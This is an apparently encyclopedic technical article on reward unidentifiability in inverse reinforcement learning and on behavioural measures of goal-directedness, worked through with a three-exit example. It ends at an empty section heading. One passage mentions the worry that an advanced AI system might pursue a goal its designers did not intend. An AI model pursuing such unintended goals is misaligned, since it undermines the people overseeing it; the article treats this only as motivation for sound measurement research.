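# Reward unidentifiability and the attribution of goals to agents under a prior over rewards

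## Rewards, policies and inferring a goal from behaviour

Reward unidentifiability means that an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its goal, because many different goals would make the same behaviour optimal. The subject belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. Economists have long worked on the closely related problem of inferring people's preferences from their choices. More recently, researchers have used the same kind of evidence to ask whether a system has a goal at all. Several of their definitions involve comparing the system's behaviour with what a whole range of possible goals would produce, without singling one out, so a system might count as goal-directed even if nobody can tell what its goal is.

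### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state or transition and formally represents a goal. A reward is multiplied by a discount rate γ, usually between 0 and 1, for each step the agent has to wait for it. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

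The return of a run through the MDP is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A policy is the agent's full rule for choosing actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that assigns every state a probability distribution over actions. A policy therefore covers even the states that the agent never reaches when following it.

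An optimal policy earns the highest expected return, but writers differ slightly on which states it must do this from. Skalse and colleagues consider only the return from the starting states, so an optimal policy may do anything in a state it never visits. Under a stricter definition, a policy must choose an action with the highest Q\*(s, a) in every state, where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

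### An example with three exits

An agent stands at a starting point. It can leave by exit A or enter a corridor, from which it must leave by exit B or exit C. It receives a reward only when it leaves.

There is no discounting, so a reward at exit B counts in full even though the agent needs one more step to get there. Most papers keep the discount factor γ strictly below 1 so that the rewards of an endless run add up to a finite number, but this is unnecessary here because every run ends after at most two steps. A reward function for this MDP is three numbers, one for each exit in the order A, B, C, and the return of a policy is the number at the exit where the agent ends up. If the agent never randomises, it has four possible policies.

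| Policy | At the start | In the corridor | Exit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | enter corridor | B | B |
| Go to C | enter corridor | C | C |
| Take A (would choose B) | A | B | A |
| Take A (would choose C) | A | C | A |

With the reward (1, 3, 2), the optimal policy is to go to B. With (3, 2, 1), the agent should take A, and both policies that do so earn 3. Only "take A (would choose B)" is optimal in the strict sense used in this example, because an agent that found itself in the corridor and chose C would get 1 when it could have had 2.

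The two policies that take A produce the same observed behaviour, so someone who only watches the agent walk out of exit A cannot tell them apart, however often the agent repeats this. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish an observer who sees the policy from one who sees only trajectories, the sequences of states and actions the agent goes through. They consider the second case more realistic in many settings, and they are surely right. Unless stated otherwise, though, the observer of the three exits knows the full policy, including what the agent would do in a corridor it never enters. This assumption deliberately favours the observer, so any remaining uncertainty about the agent's goal does not come from having watched too little of the agent in this environment.

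### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function an agent is optimising from its behaviour in a known environment. Ng and Russell gave the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and immediately encountered a problem they called degeneracy, which is that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards.

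Amin and Singh trace the trouble to three sources, and an agent that goes to B shows all of them. The reward (0, 0, 0) makes every policy optimal, this one included, so no behaviour can ever rule out an agent that does not care. Then (1, 3, 2) and (10, 30, 20) differ only in units, like a price in dollars and the same price in cents, and adding 5 to all three numbers changes nothing either. But (2, 3, 1) also sends the agent to B, and here the difference is real. Block exit B, and an agent with the reward (1, 3, 2) will go to C while one with (2, 3, 1) leaves by A. Nothing in the original behaviour separates them, and more of the same behaviour will not help, since Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity survives even an infinite amount of data. (In longer decision problems there is yet another source, potential shaping, which moves reward around between steps without altering which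 policies are optimal.)

Ng and Russell responded with a rule for choosing one reward from the many, preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by a wide margin. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), preferred to keep the whole set and assign probabilities to the rewards in it. They gave the example of a four-state MDP in which a high reward at any one of three different states would explain the agent's policy, and argued that only a probability distribution could represent what an observer knows in such a case.

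Their method has four parts. The prior is a probability distribution over reward functions, fixed before the observer sees any behaviour. An observer with no information might spread it evenly over all rewards within some bounds; one who expects most states to be worthless might concentrate it near zero. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward were the agent's own, and it requires a model of how agents choose. In Ramachandran and Amir's model the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α Q\*(s, a)), so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen, and α expresses how much the observer trusts the agent's competence. Bayes' rule then combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over rewards after the behaviour has come in:

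P(reward | behaviour) = P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward) / P(behaviour)

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all rewards, weighted by the prior. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant that is hard to compute and that their sampling algorithm does not need. But it is the most important quantity for definitions of goal-directedness that average over rewards.

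Suppose, for example, that an observer gives a prior probability of one third to each of three rewards, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that α is about 1.39, so the agent picks an action worth 1 over an action worth 0 four times in five and chooses between two actions of equal worth with equal probability. The observer sees the agent enter the corridor and leave by B.

| Reward | Chance of entering the corridor | Chance of then choosing B | Likelihood | Posterior |
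|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A pays | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Only B pays | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Only C pays | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The marginal likelihood is the average of the three likelihoods, (0.10 + 0.64 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.30. Dividing each likelihood by their sum, 0.90, gives the posterior.

### Which goal, and whether there is one

The 71 per cent in the last column is the probability that the agent wants exit B, assuming it has one of the candidate goals. It is not evidence that the agent has a goal. If there were no agent and a fair coin decided the turn at both points, then whenever the coin happened to lead to B, the observer would fill in the same table and arrive at the same posterior. Bayes' rule divides by the marginal likelihood, which makes the posterior add up to one however badly all the candidate rewards predict the behaviour, so the same procedure would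 attribute a goal even to a falling stone.

Whether a system has a goal is a separate question from which goal it has, and the literature on goal-directedness grew out of this distinction. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that IRL can infer an agent's intentions but does not determine whether the observed system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, similarly distinguish IRL, which is used to identify the goal a system is optimising, from their own question of to what extent the system can be seen as optimising a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also separates the two questions and adds a third, which is how a system's goals relate to its behaviour.

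The marginal likelihood cancels when we compare possible goals, but it matters when we ask whether the agent has a goal at all. In the calculation above, the behaviour had a probability of 0.30 under the hypothesis that the agent wants one of the three exits, and 0.25 under the coin. The evidence therefore favours a goal over no goal by a factor of only 1.2, and it would be odd to call anything an agent on that basis. Yet the same run raised the probability that B is the goal from 33 to 71 per cent. Conversely, a set of rewards may jointly predict a behaviour very well without any one of them standing out.

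*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) starts from the worry that an advanced AI system might pursue a goal its designers did not intend, and observes that this presupposes a system whose behaviour is coherent and goal-directed. A safety evaluator would therefore want to know whether the system is pursuing a goal even before anyone can say what the goal is.

### The intentional stance

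Most of the definitions start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Taking this stance towards a thing means treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively.

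Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the intentional stance with a chess computer. Its opponent could in principle predict its next move from the physics of the circuits or from the program, but both are hopelessly complicated, so it is more practical to ask what the best move would be. Whether to adopt the stance is then a pragmatic choice. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, insists that although anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, how well it would work is an objective fact.

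Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that the strategy works on everything. If we credit the lectern in his lecture room with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to remain there, we always predict correctly that it will stay put. He replies that we learn nothing from this prediction. We already knew that the lectern would not move, and we chose the desire to match.

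The lectern problem also arises with the three exits. Each of the four policies is optimal for some reward, and (0, 0, 0) makes all four optimal. Since any behaviour is optimal for some reward, this cannot be what goal-directedness means. A workable definition has to require predictive power, so it must specify what behaviour a goal leads one to expect and the baseline that prediction has to beat. Orseau and colleagues, for example, compare explanations by goals with explanations of the system as a mere device that maps inputs to outputs, while MacDermott and colleagues measure the improvement over a prediction of random choice.

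*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that any behavioural measure depends on what its formalism has already assumed about goals and agents. The three-exit example makes such an assumption by attaching rewards to exits. A reward of this kind can express a preference for B but not the goal of leaving by a different exit each day, so an agent that pursued that goal perfectly would look much like one that chose at random.

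## Which rewards produce the same behaviour

An agent that never makes mistakes goes to exit B under each of the rewards (1, 3, 2), (2, 6, 4), (6, 8, 7) and (2, 3, 1). A change to the reward that does not affect behaviour is called an invariance. Which changes are invariances depends on how the agent chooses and on the environment, so two rewards can be equivalent for one kind of agent or building but not for another.

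### Scaling and potential shaping

Positive scaling replaces R with R′ = cR, where c > 0. This multiplies the expected return of every policy by c, so the best policy under R is also the best under R′.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with 0 for terminal states (those in which a run ends). Then change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

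R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step the agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. The proof adds up the extra reward over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

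[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes. The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel the same way, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run ends in a terminal state, Φ(sₙ) is 0. If it goes on forever and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to 0. Either way the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the agent doesn't control that. The same argument works from any later state, so Q\*(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action a, and the differences between actions don't change.

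If the corridor in the three-exit example has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward (1, 3, 2) becomes the following.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave by A | 1 | 1 |
| Enter the corridor | 0 | 5 |
| Leave the corridor by B | 3 | −2 |
| Leave the corridor by C | 2 | −3 |

Going to B still earns 5 − 2 = 3 in total, going to C earns 5 − 3 = 2, and taking A earns 1, although the right-hand column seems to show an agent that loves corridors and dislikes leaving them.

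Adding 5 to the reward at all three exits, which changes (1, 3, 2) to (6, 8, 7), is also potential shaping. The potential is −5 at both the start and the corridor, so shaping adds nothing when the agent enters the corridor and adds 5 when it leaves. Adding the same constant to every exit is the only potential shaping that keeps rewards only at the exits.

Without discounting, the proof works only if every run ends. If the agent could stay in the corridor forever without penalty, an agent with the reward (−1, −1, −1) would stay there and one with (4, 4, 4) would leave.

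*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al.) studies shaping, which gives agents extra rewards for making progress so that they train faster. It traces some well-known bugs in this practice to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. In the example of the three exits, suppose an agent with the reward (3, 2, 1) gets an extra 5 for entering the corridor, and the 5 is not deducted at the exits. The agent will go to B for a total of 7 when it should have taken A. The paper also shows a converse, that any transformation other than positive scaling and potential shaping can make a suboptimal policy look optimal unless one knows something more about the MDP.

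### Changes that depend on the environment

An observer usually does know something more about the MDP, namely its transition probabilities, and this adds further invariances. Skalse and colleagues call one of them S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. If an action can lead to several states, the agent's choice depends only on the average reward for taking it, so R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever

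E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

for every state s and action a, with the average taken over the states that might follow.

Suppose the corridor floor is wet. An agent that heads for B reaches it three times in four and otherwise slides into C, while an agent that heads for C always arrives. If the reward is 3 for reaching B and 2 for sliding into C, heading for B is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.75 on average. If the reward is 1 for reaching B and 8 for sliding into C, heading for B is also worth 2.75. If heading for C is worth 2 in both cases, both agents head for B, though most of the second agent's expected reward comes from sliding into C. On a dry floor, each action has only one possible outcome, so S′-redistribution can change only the rewards for transitions that never happen.

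S′-redistribution is possible only if the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. In many papers, the reward depends only on the current state and the action, so this invariance does not arise.

Skalse and colleagues go on to describe every change that keeps the set of optimal actions the same. R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ on states such that, for every state s and action a,

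E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. Ψ(s) turns out to be the best expected return available from s under R₂. The actions that were optimal under R₁ attain it, and all others fall short. Nothing restricts how far short they fall, which is what makes this class so large. It contains scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution as special cases, but it also contains the change from (1, 3, 2) to (2, 3, 1), or to (−1000, 3, 2.9). For an agent that goes to B, any reward will do as long as B has the highest number.

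### The feasible set

The feasible set consists of all rewards for which the observed policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised this set by linear inequalities for rewards that depend only on the current state. Number the actions so that the policy takes a₁ in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, let Pₐ be the matrix under another action a, and let R be the vector of rewards, with one entry per state.

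The value V of following the policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The agent gets the reward of its current state whatever it does, so the policy is optimal exactly when a₁ leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition, P₁V ≥ PₐV, from the definition of an optimal policy. Substituting for V gives the form in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*:

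(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Each pair of a state and an alternative action gives one inequality, which is linear in R with 0 on the right. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number, or adding two feasible rewards, therefore gives another feasible reward, so the feasible set is a convex cone. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves that the feasible set is still a closed convex cone when states and actions are continuous.

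With the reward for the three exits written as (x, y, z), the cones are easy to list.

| Policy | Feasible rewards |
|---|---|
| Go to B | y ≥ x and y ≥ z |
| Go to C | z ≥ x and z ≥ y |
| Take A (would choose B) | x ≥ y ≥ z |
| Take A (would choose C) | x ≥ z ≥ y |

Going to B reveals the agent's favourite exit but not how it ranks the other two. Going to A reveals its full ranking, provided the observer knows what it would have done in the corridor. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that earlier work required the expert's policy in every state, and uses a less restrictive definition. If only the route the agent takes has to be optimal, the last two cones merge into one, x ≥ y and x ≥ z.

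Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the same cone geometrically. They represent a policy by its occupancy measure d, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return is then proportional to r·d, the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a reward r is feasible for an expert with occupancy measure dₑ if r·(dₑ − d) ≥ 0 for every d in the polytope. In the example with three exits, we only need the probability of each exit, so the polytope is a triangle with a corner for each exit. "Go to B" is one corner, and its feasible rewards are those for which no other point in the triangle has a higher return.

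Kim and colleagues fix the scale of rewards by considering only those that are non-negative and sum to 1. This still allows rewards that are the same everywhere, which make every policy optimal.

There is also a recipe for building feasible rewards. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives it for runs of limited length. Leaving out the dependence on the time step, it is

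R(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(S′)] − penalty(s, a)

where V can be any function that is 0 once the run is over, and the penalty is 0 for actions the expert takes and anything from 0 upwards for actions it avoids. The first two terms are what potential shaping makes of a reward of zero, with −V as the potential. For "go to B", set V to 3 at the start and in the corridor. A penalty of 2 on exit A and 1 on exit C gives (1, 3, 2), and swapping the penalties gives (2, 3, 1). The expert's behaviour settles which actions may carry a penalty but not how large the penalty is.

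### What each kind of evidence determines

An observer might learn about a reward by watching a perfect policy, by watching an agent that makes mistakes, or by asking someone which of two runs they prefer. Skalse and colleagues compare such sources by treating each as a function f that takes a reward and returns data. Two rewards belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), because an observer could not tell them apart even with unlimited data from that source. These groups make up the invariance partition of f.

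If a function g gives the same output for every two rewards that f gives the same output, then f is no more ambiguous than g, and the partition of f refines that of g. The comparison also works when g represents a use for the reward rather than a source of data. For example, if g returns the optimal policies for a reward, then the output of f is enough to find an optimal policy as long as the partition of f refines that of g.

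Anything computed from a function f of the reward leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as f does. The optimal Q-function Q\* is unchanged by S′-redistribution. A noisy policy computed from Q\* is unchanged by both S′-redistribution and potential shaping. An observer could work out the set of optimal policies from the noisy policy, and that set is unchanged by every transformation of the reward that preserves optimality.

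The theorems cover two kinds of noisy agent. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses as in Ramachandran and Amir's model, valuing each action as if it were going to act perfectly afterwards. A maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) agent trades off reward against keeping its choices random, and takes its own future randomness into account. Its action probabilities are proportional to exp(α Q(s, a)), but Q is now the soft Q-function, which satisfies

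Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + (γ/α) log Σ exp(α Q(S′, a′))]

with the sum running over the actions a′ available in the next state.

The results use a few more terms. A mask of some transitions lets their rewards take any values. A transition is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if it cannot occur in any run from a starting state. Shaping is k-initial if the potential equals k in every starting state, and zero-initial if k = 0. A fragment is any finite stretch of a trajectory. In noisy comparisons, the probability of preferring one of two trajectories is proportional to exp(αG), where G is that trajectory's return.

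| Evidence, in unlimited quantity | Determines the reward up to |
|---|---|
| Q-function of a known policy, optimal Q-function or soft Q-function | S′-redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational policy or MCE policy, with α fixed | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Trajectories from either of these policies | the same, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action, or the set of all optimal policies | optimality-preserving transformations |
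| Trajectories from an optimal policy that uses every optimal action | transformations that preserve the optimal actions in the states it visits |
| Returns of possible trajectories from starting states | zero-initial shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of possible fragments | a mask of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of possible trajectories from starting states | k-initial shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions |
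| Preferences between lotteries over such trajectories | k-initial shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions |

Noiseless comparisons do not fit neatly into the table because the changes in reward they fail to detect depend on the MDP. Comparisons of fragments never detect positive scaling or a mask of impossible transitions. Depending on the MDP, they may also miss other changes, up to any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. Comparisons of whole trajectories from starting states never detect k-initial shaping, positive scaling or a mask of unreachable transitions. Skalse and colleagues prove this only as a lower bound, and in some MDPs other changes also go undetected.

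The condition that an optimal policy "uses every optimal action" lets the observer infer that any action the agent never takes is worse than the ones it does take. Without it, an action the agent never takes may be just as good as one it takes, and rewards no longer fall into separate groups. The reward (3, 3, 1) shares the optimal policy "go to B" with (1, 3, 2), and it shares "take A (would choose B)" with (3, 2, 1), yet (1, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 1) have no optimal policy in common. The feasible sets of different policies therefore overlap, and all of them contain the all-zero reward. Skalse and colleagues also assume that the policy depends on the reward only through the set of optimal actions. Otherwise an agent indifferent between two actions could in principle encode its whole reward function in the decimal places of its probability of picking one of them.

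Most of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because they give only a ranking, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent has to choose between exit C and a coin toss between A and B. The rewards (0, 3, 2) and (0, 5, 2) for A, B and C both rank B first and A last. But the coin toss is worth 1.5 under the first reward, so the agent should take C, and 2.5 under the second, so the agent should toss the coin.

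Two sources of data can together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone if each distinguishes rewards that the other does not. For example, Q-functions change under potential shaping but not under S′-redistribution, whereas the returns of whole trajectories change under S′-redistribution but not under some potential shaping.

### Why mistakes are informative

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that makes none. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes small mistakes more often than large ones, so its behaviour shows how much better the best action is, while a perfect agent's behaviour shows only which action is best. With α at about 1.39, as in the earlier calculation, one extra unit of value makes an action four times as likely. Under the four rewards that all led the perfect agent to B, the exit probabilities are as follows.

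| Reward | Exit A | Exit B | Exit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 2) | 5.9% | 75.3% | 18.8% |
| (6, 8, 7) | 5.9% | 75.3% | 18.8% |
| (2, 6, 4) | 0.4% | 93.8% | 5.9% |
| (2, 3, 1) | 20.0% | 75.3% | 4.7% |

An observer who knows α can work backwards from the agent's choices to its reward. Under (1, 3, 2), the agent in the corridor chooses B four times as often as C, so B is worth one unit more than C. At the start, it enters the corridor sixteen times as often as it takes A, so B is worth two units more than A. The reward must be (k − 2, k, k − 1) for some unknown constant k. An MCE agent with the same reward has slightly different exit probabilities (4.8, 76.2 and 19.0 per cent), but its choices also determine the reward only up to an added constant.

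The general proof for Boltzmann-rational agents works the same way. Dividing an action's probability by that of the most likely action, taking the logarithm, and dividing by α gives the action's advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), where V\*(s) is the best expected return available from s. If two rewards have the same advantages everywhere, shaping the first with Φ = V₁\* − V₂\* gives it the same Q-function as the second. The Q-function determines the average reward of every action, because E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q\*(s, a) − γE[V\*(S′)]. After shaping, the two rewards can therefore differ only in how this average is divided among the possible next states, which is S′-redistribution.

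Noisy comparisons of fragments can reveal even more, because a person can compare a single transition with doing nothing. If they prefer the transition with probability p, its reward is (1/α) log(p/(1 − p)), so only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined.

However, all this information comes from the assumed form of the noise. An agent that picked the wrong action one time in five, regardless of the stakes, would reveal only the order of its options. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely exactly Boltzmann-rational, and that their results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arise. Even the scale of the reward can be recovered only because α is fixed in advance, since doubling the reward and halving α gives the same policy.

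Kim and colleagues extract information from mistakes without a model of noise. They ask for an upper limit ε on how much return each demonstrator loses, and keep the rewards that respect every demonstrator's limit. Suppose one demonstrator, known to be perfect, goes to B and another, who loses at most 0.1, goes to C. We learn from the second demonstrator that B is worth at most 0.1 more than C, which we could not have learned from the first. Such a limit is meaningful only once the units of reward are fixed, so the resulting set is no longer a cone, and Kim and colleagues therefore need rewards that add up to 1. Their method replaces an assumption about the shape of the noise with one about its size, which may be easier to defend.

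### Agents that do not discount exponentially

The formula for potential shaping contains γ, so it is specific to agents that discount exponentially, which give a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), models people better.

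A hyperbolic discounter can change which plan it prefers just because time passes. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for 30. It can also go home for 0, either immediately or after buying the membership. With k = 1, the full plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home. Once it has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

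Such an agent's behaviour depends on how it deals with the conflict. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership believing it will exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys the membership. One reward function therefore produces three behaviours. Under exponential discounting, the only kind that never leads to such reversals, all three agents act optimally.

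Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each agent, with its own Q-function in the exponent, and prove that the naïve and sophisticated policies determine the reward up to a corresponding form of potential shaping. Two rewards differ by naïve potential shaping if

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ, where both Q-functions are those of the naïve agent, and sophisticated potential shaping has the same definition with the sophisticated agent's Q-functions. These results hold in episodic environments, in which every run ends within a fixed number of steps. There is no simple formula for the new reward, because in general these Q-functions do not satisfy an equation linking each state only to the next. One has to compute the reward backwards from the end of the run, and the answer depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate leave an exact result for resolute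 agents open.

A more troubling result applies when someone learns a reward from an agent with one discount function and uses it with another. An environment is non-trivial if the agent's choice of action can affect its chance of reaching some non-terminal state. In any non-trivial episodic environment, unless the two discount functions give the same relative weight to the first two steps, for every reward R₁ there is another reward R₂ that produces the same policy under the first discount function and a different one under the second. This holds for all three kinds of agent.

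Suppose the agent in the three-exit example gives a reward on the second step half the weight of one on the first. Under (1, 3, 2), entering the corridor is worth 1.5 and taking A is worth 1. Adding a reward of 2.5 for entering and subtracting 5 from the reward at both corridor exits leaves the value of entering at 2.5 + ½(3 − 5) = 1.5. B still beats C by 1, so even the agent's mistakes stay the same. But someone who does not discount would value B at 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 under the new rewards and conclude that the agent should take A, whereas under the original rewards they would have sent it to B.

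This means that even unlimited data on how impatient people behave is not enough to infer what would be best for them in the long run. The problem comes from the mismatch between the two discount functions and does not depend on the psychology of hyperbolic discounting, since the halving in the example could just as well be exponential discounting with γ = 0.5.

### Which invariances survive a change of environment

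For agents that discount exponentially with a fixed discount factor, some invariances hold for all transition probabilities, while others can fail when the transition probabilities change.

| Change to the reward | Perfect agent, same environment | Boltzmann-rational agent with α known, same environment | Perfect agent, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | same behaviour | different behaviour | same behaviour |
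| Potential shaping | same behaviour | same behaviour | same behaviour |
| S′-redistribution | same behaviour | same behaviour | may differ |
| Other optimality-preserving transformations | same behaviour | different behaviour | may differ |

Scaling or shaping a reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are, because the proofs don't depend on those probabilities. There is good reason to treat rewards that differ only by scaling or shaping as the same goal written differently, at least for an agent that makes no mistakes.

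S′-redistribution, by contrast, can change what an agent does when the transition probabilities change. Once the wet floor dries, an agent that got 3 for reaching B and 2 for sliding into C still heads for B, while one that got 1 and 8 switches to C. The discrepancy can be arbitrarily large. For example, a reward of −100 for reaching B and 311 for sliding into C also averages 2.75 on the wet floor. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities for a state and action change, then for any value there is a reward that was indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment and gives that action that value on average in the new one. The theorem depends on letting the reward vary with the next state, so an observer can avoid the problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action, if that assumption is justified.

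Rewards related by the remaining optimality-preserving transformations can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes, even without a chance element. Blocking exit B separates (1, 3, 2) from (2, 3, 1), because the best remaining exit is different under each. Unblocking a door the agent could never reach could also change its behaviour, depending on a reward that the observer had been free to set at any value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch use this sensitivity to reduce the ambiguity by combining demonstrations from sufficiently different environments.

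## Definitions that average over possible rewards

Demonstrations from several environments can narrow down an agent's reward, but an observer can judge whether the agent has any goal without doing so. The observer only needs to compare the marginal likelihood of the behaviour, averaged over possible rewards, with its probability under an account without goals. Orseau and colleagues and Xu and Rivera both define goal-directedness along these lines. They differ mainly in the account without goals. Orseau and colleagues use simple reactive rules, while Xu and Rivera use policies picked at random.

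### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues describe a system by the input it receives and the output it returns at each step. A device is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next output given the inputs and outputs so far. An agent is a reward function together with a policy that pursues it more or less competently. Every system fits both descriptions, so Orseau and colleagues ask which one predicts it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo maps each board position straight to a move, so it is as reactive as a thermostat. But it is much simpler to describe as an agent with the goal of winning at Go than as a device with a great many apparently arbitrary weights.

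The observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, and so averages over all of them. The device mixture is

M_d = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, device d)

where the weights w_d are a prior over devices and add up to 1. The agent mixture M_g has the same form, with a sum over reward functions, so it is the marginal likelihood of the behaviour.

To calculate it, the observer needs the probability of the behaviour given a goal. Orseau and colleagues assume an ε-greedy agent, which takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, whatever the stakes. Since ε is unknown too, they average over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two actions at each step, one of them strictly better, and the system took the better one on T⁺ of its T steps. The average is then

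P(behaviour | goal) = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. With ties or with more actions, each step adds a factor that divides the probability evenly among the optimal actions, or among the others if the system made a mistake.

The observer starts with even odds between the two mixtures, and Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

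Suppose each of the three exits is a possible goal, and a single run ends at B. The run has probability 1/3 if the goal is B, 1/6 if it is C and 1/12 if it is A, which averages to about 0.19. For the device mixture, suppose a device has one fixed but unknown tendency at the start and another in the corridor, with all values equally likely beforehand. The first choice at each place then has probability 1/2, so the run has probability 0.25. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 44 per cent.

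If the system goes to B ten times in a row, the probability of the agent description rises to 66 per cent, and after a hundred times it is 94 per cent. The device mixture fits two habits separately, and each multiplies its likelihood by 1/11 over ten runs. The goal of reaching B covers both choices with a single error rate, which gives a factor of 1/21, with a further factor of 1/3 because B was one of three possible goals. The agent description is more probable because it explains different decisions by the same goal.

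A system that always leaves by A makes only one decision, and there is nothing to tie together. Over ten runs both mixtures come to 1/11, and the probability of an agent stays at 50 per cent however often the system repeats itself. (Two thirds of the agent mixture's 1/11 actually comes from agents that want B or C and reliably do the wrong thing, because ε can be anything up to 1.)

The result depends on which devices are in the mixture. In principle, it could contain every computer program, each with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. But one such program combines a general-purpose planner with a goal, which effectively makes it an agent. However long the observer watches, the probability that the agent description gives the behaviour can then exceed the device mixture's by at most a fixed factor, set by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider also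 penalising programs for running time, which would make planners less probable in the device mixture. But their framework doesn't penalise agents for planning, so everything may then start to look like an agent. To counter this, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. They accept that the final probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

### Trajectories in a gridworld

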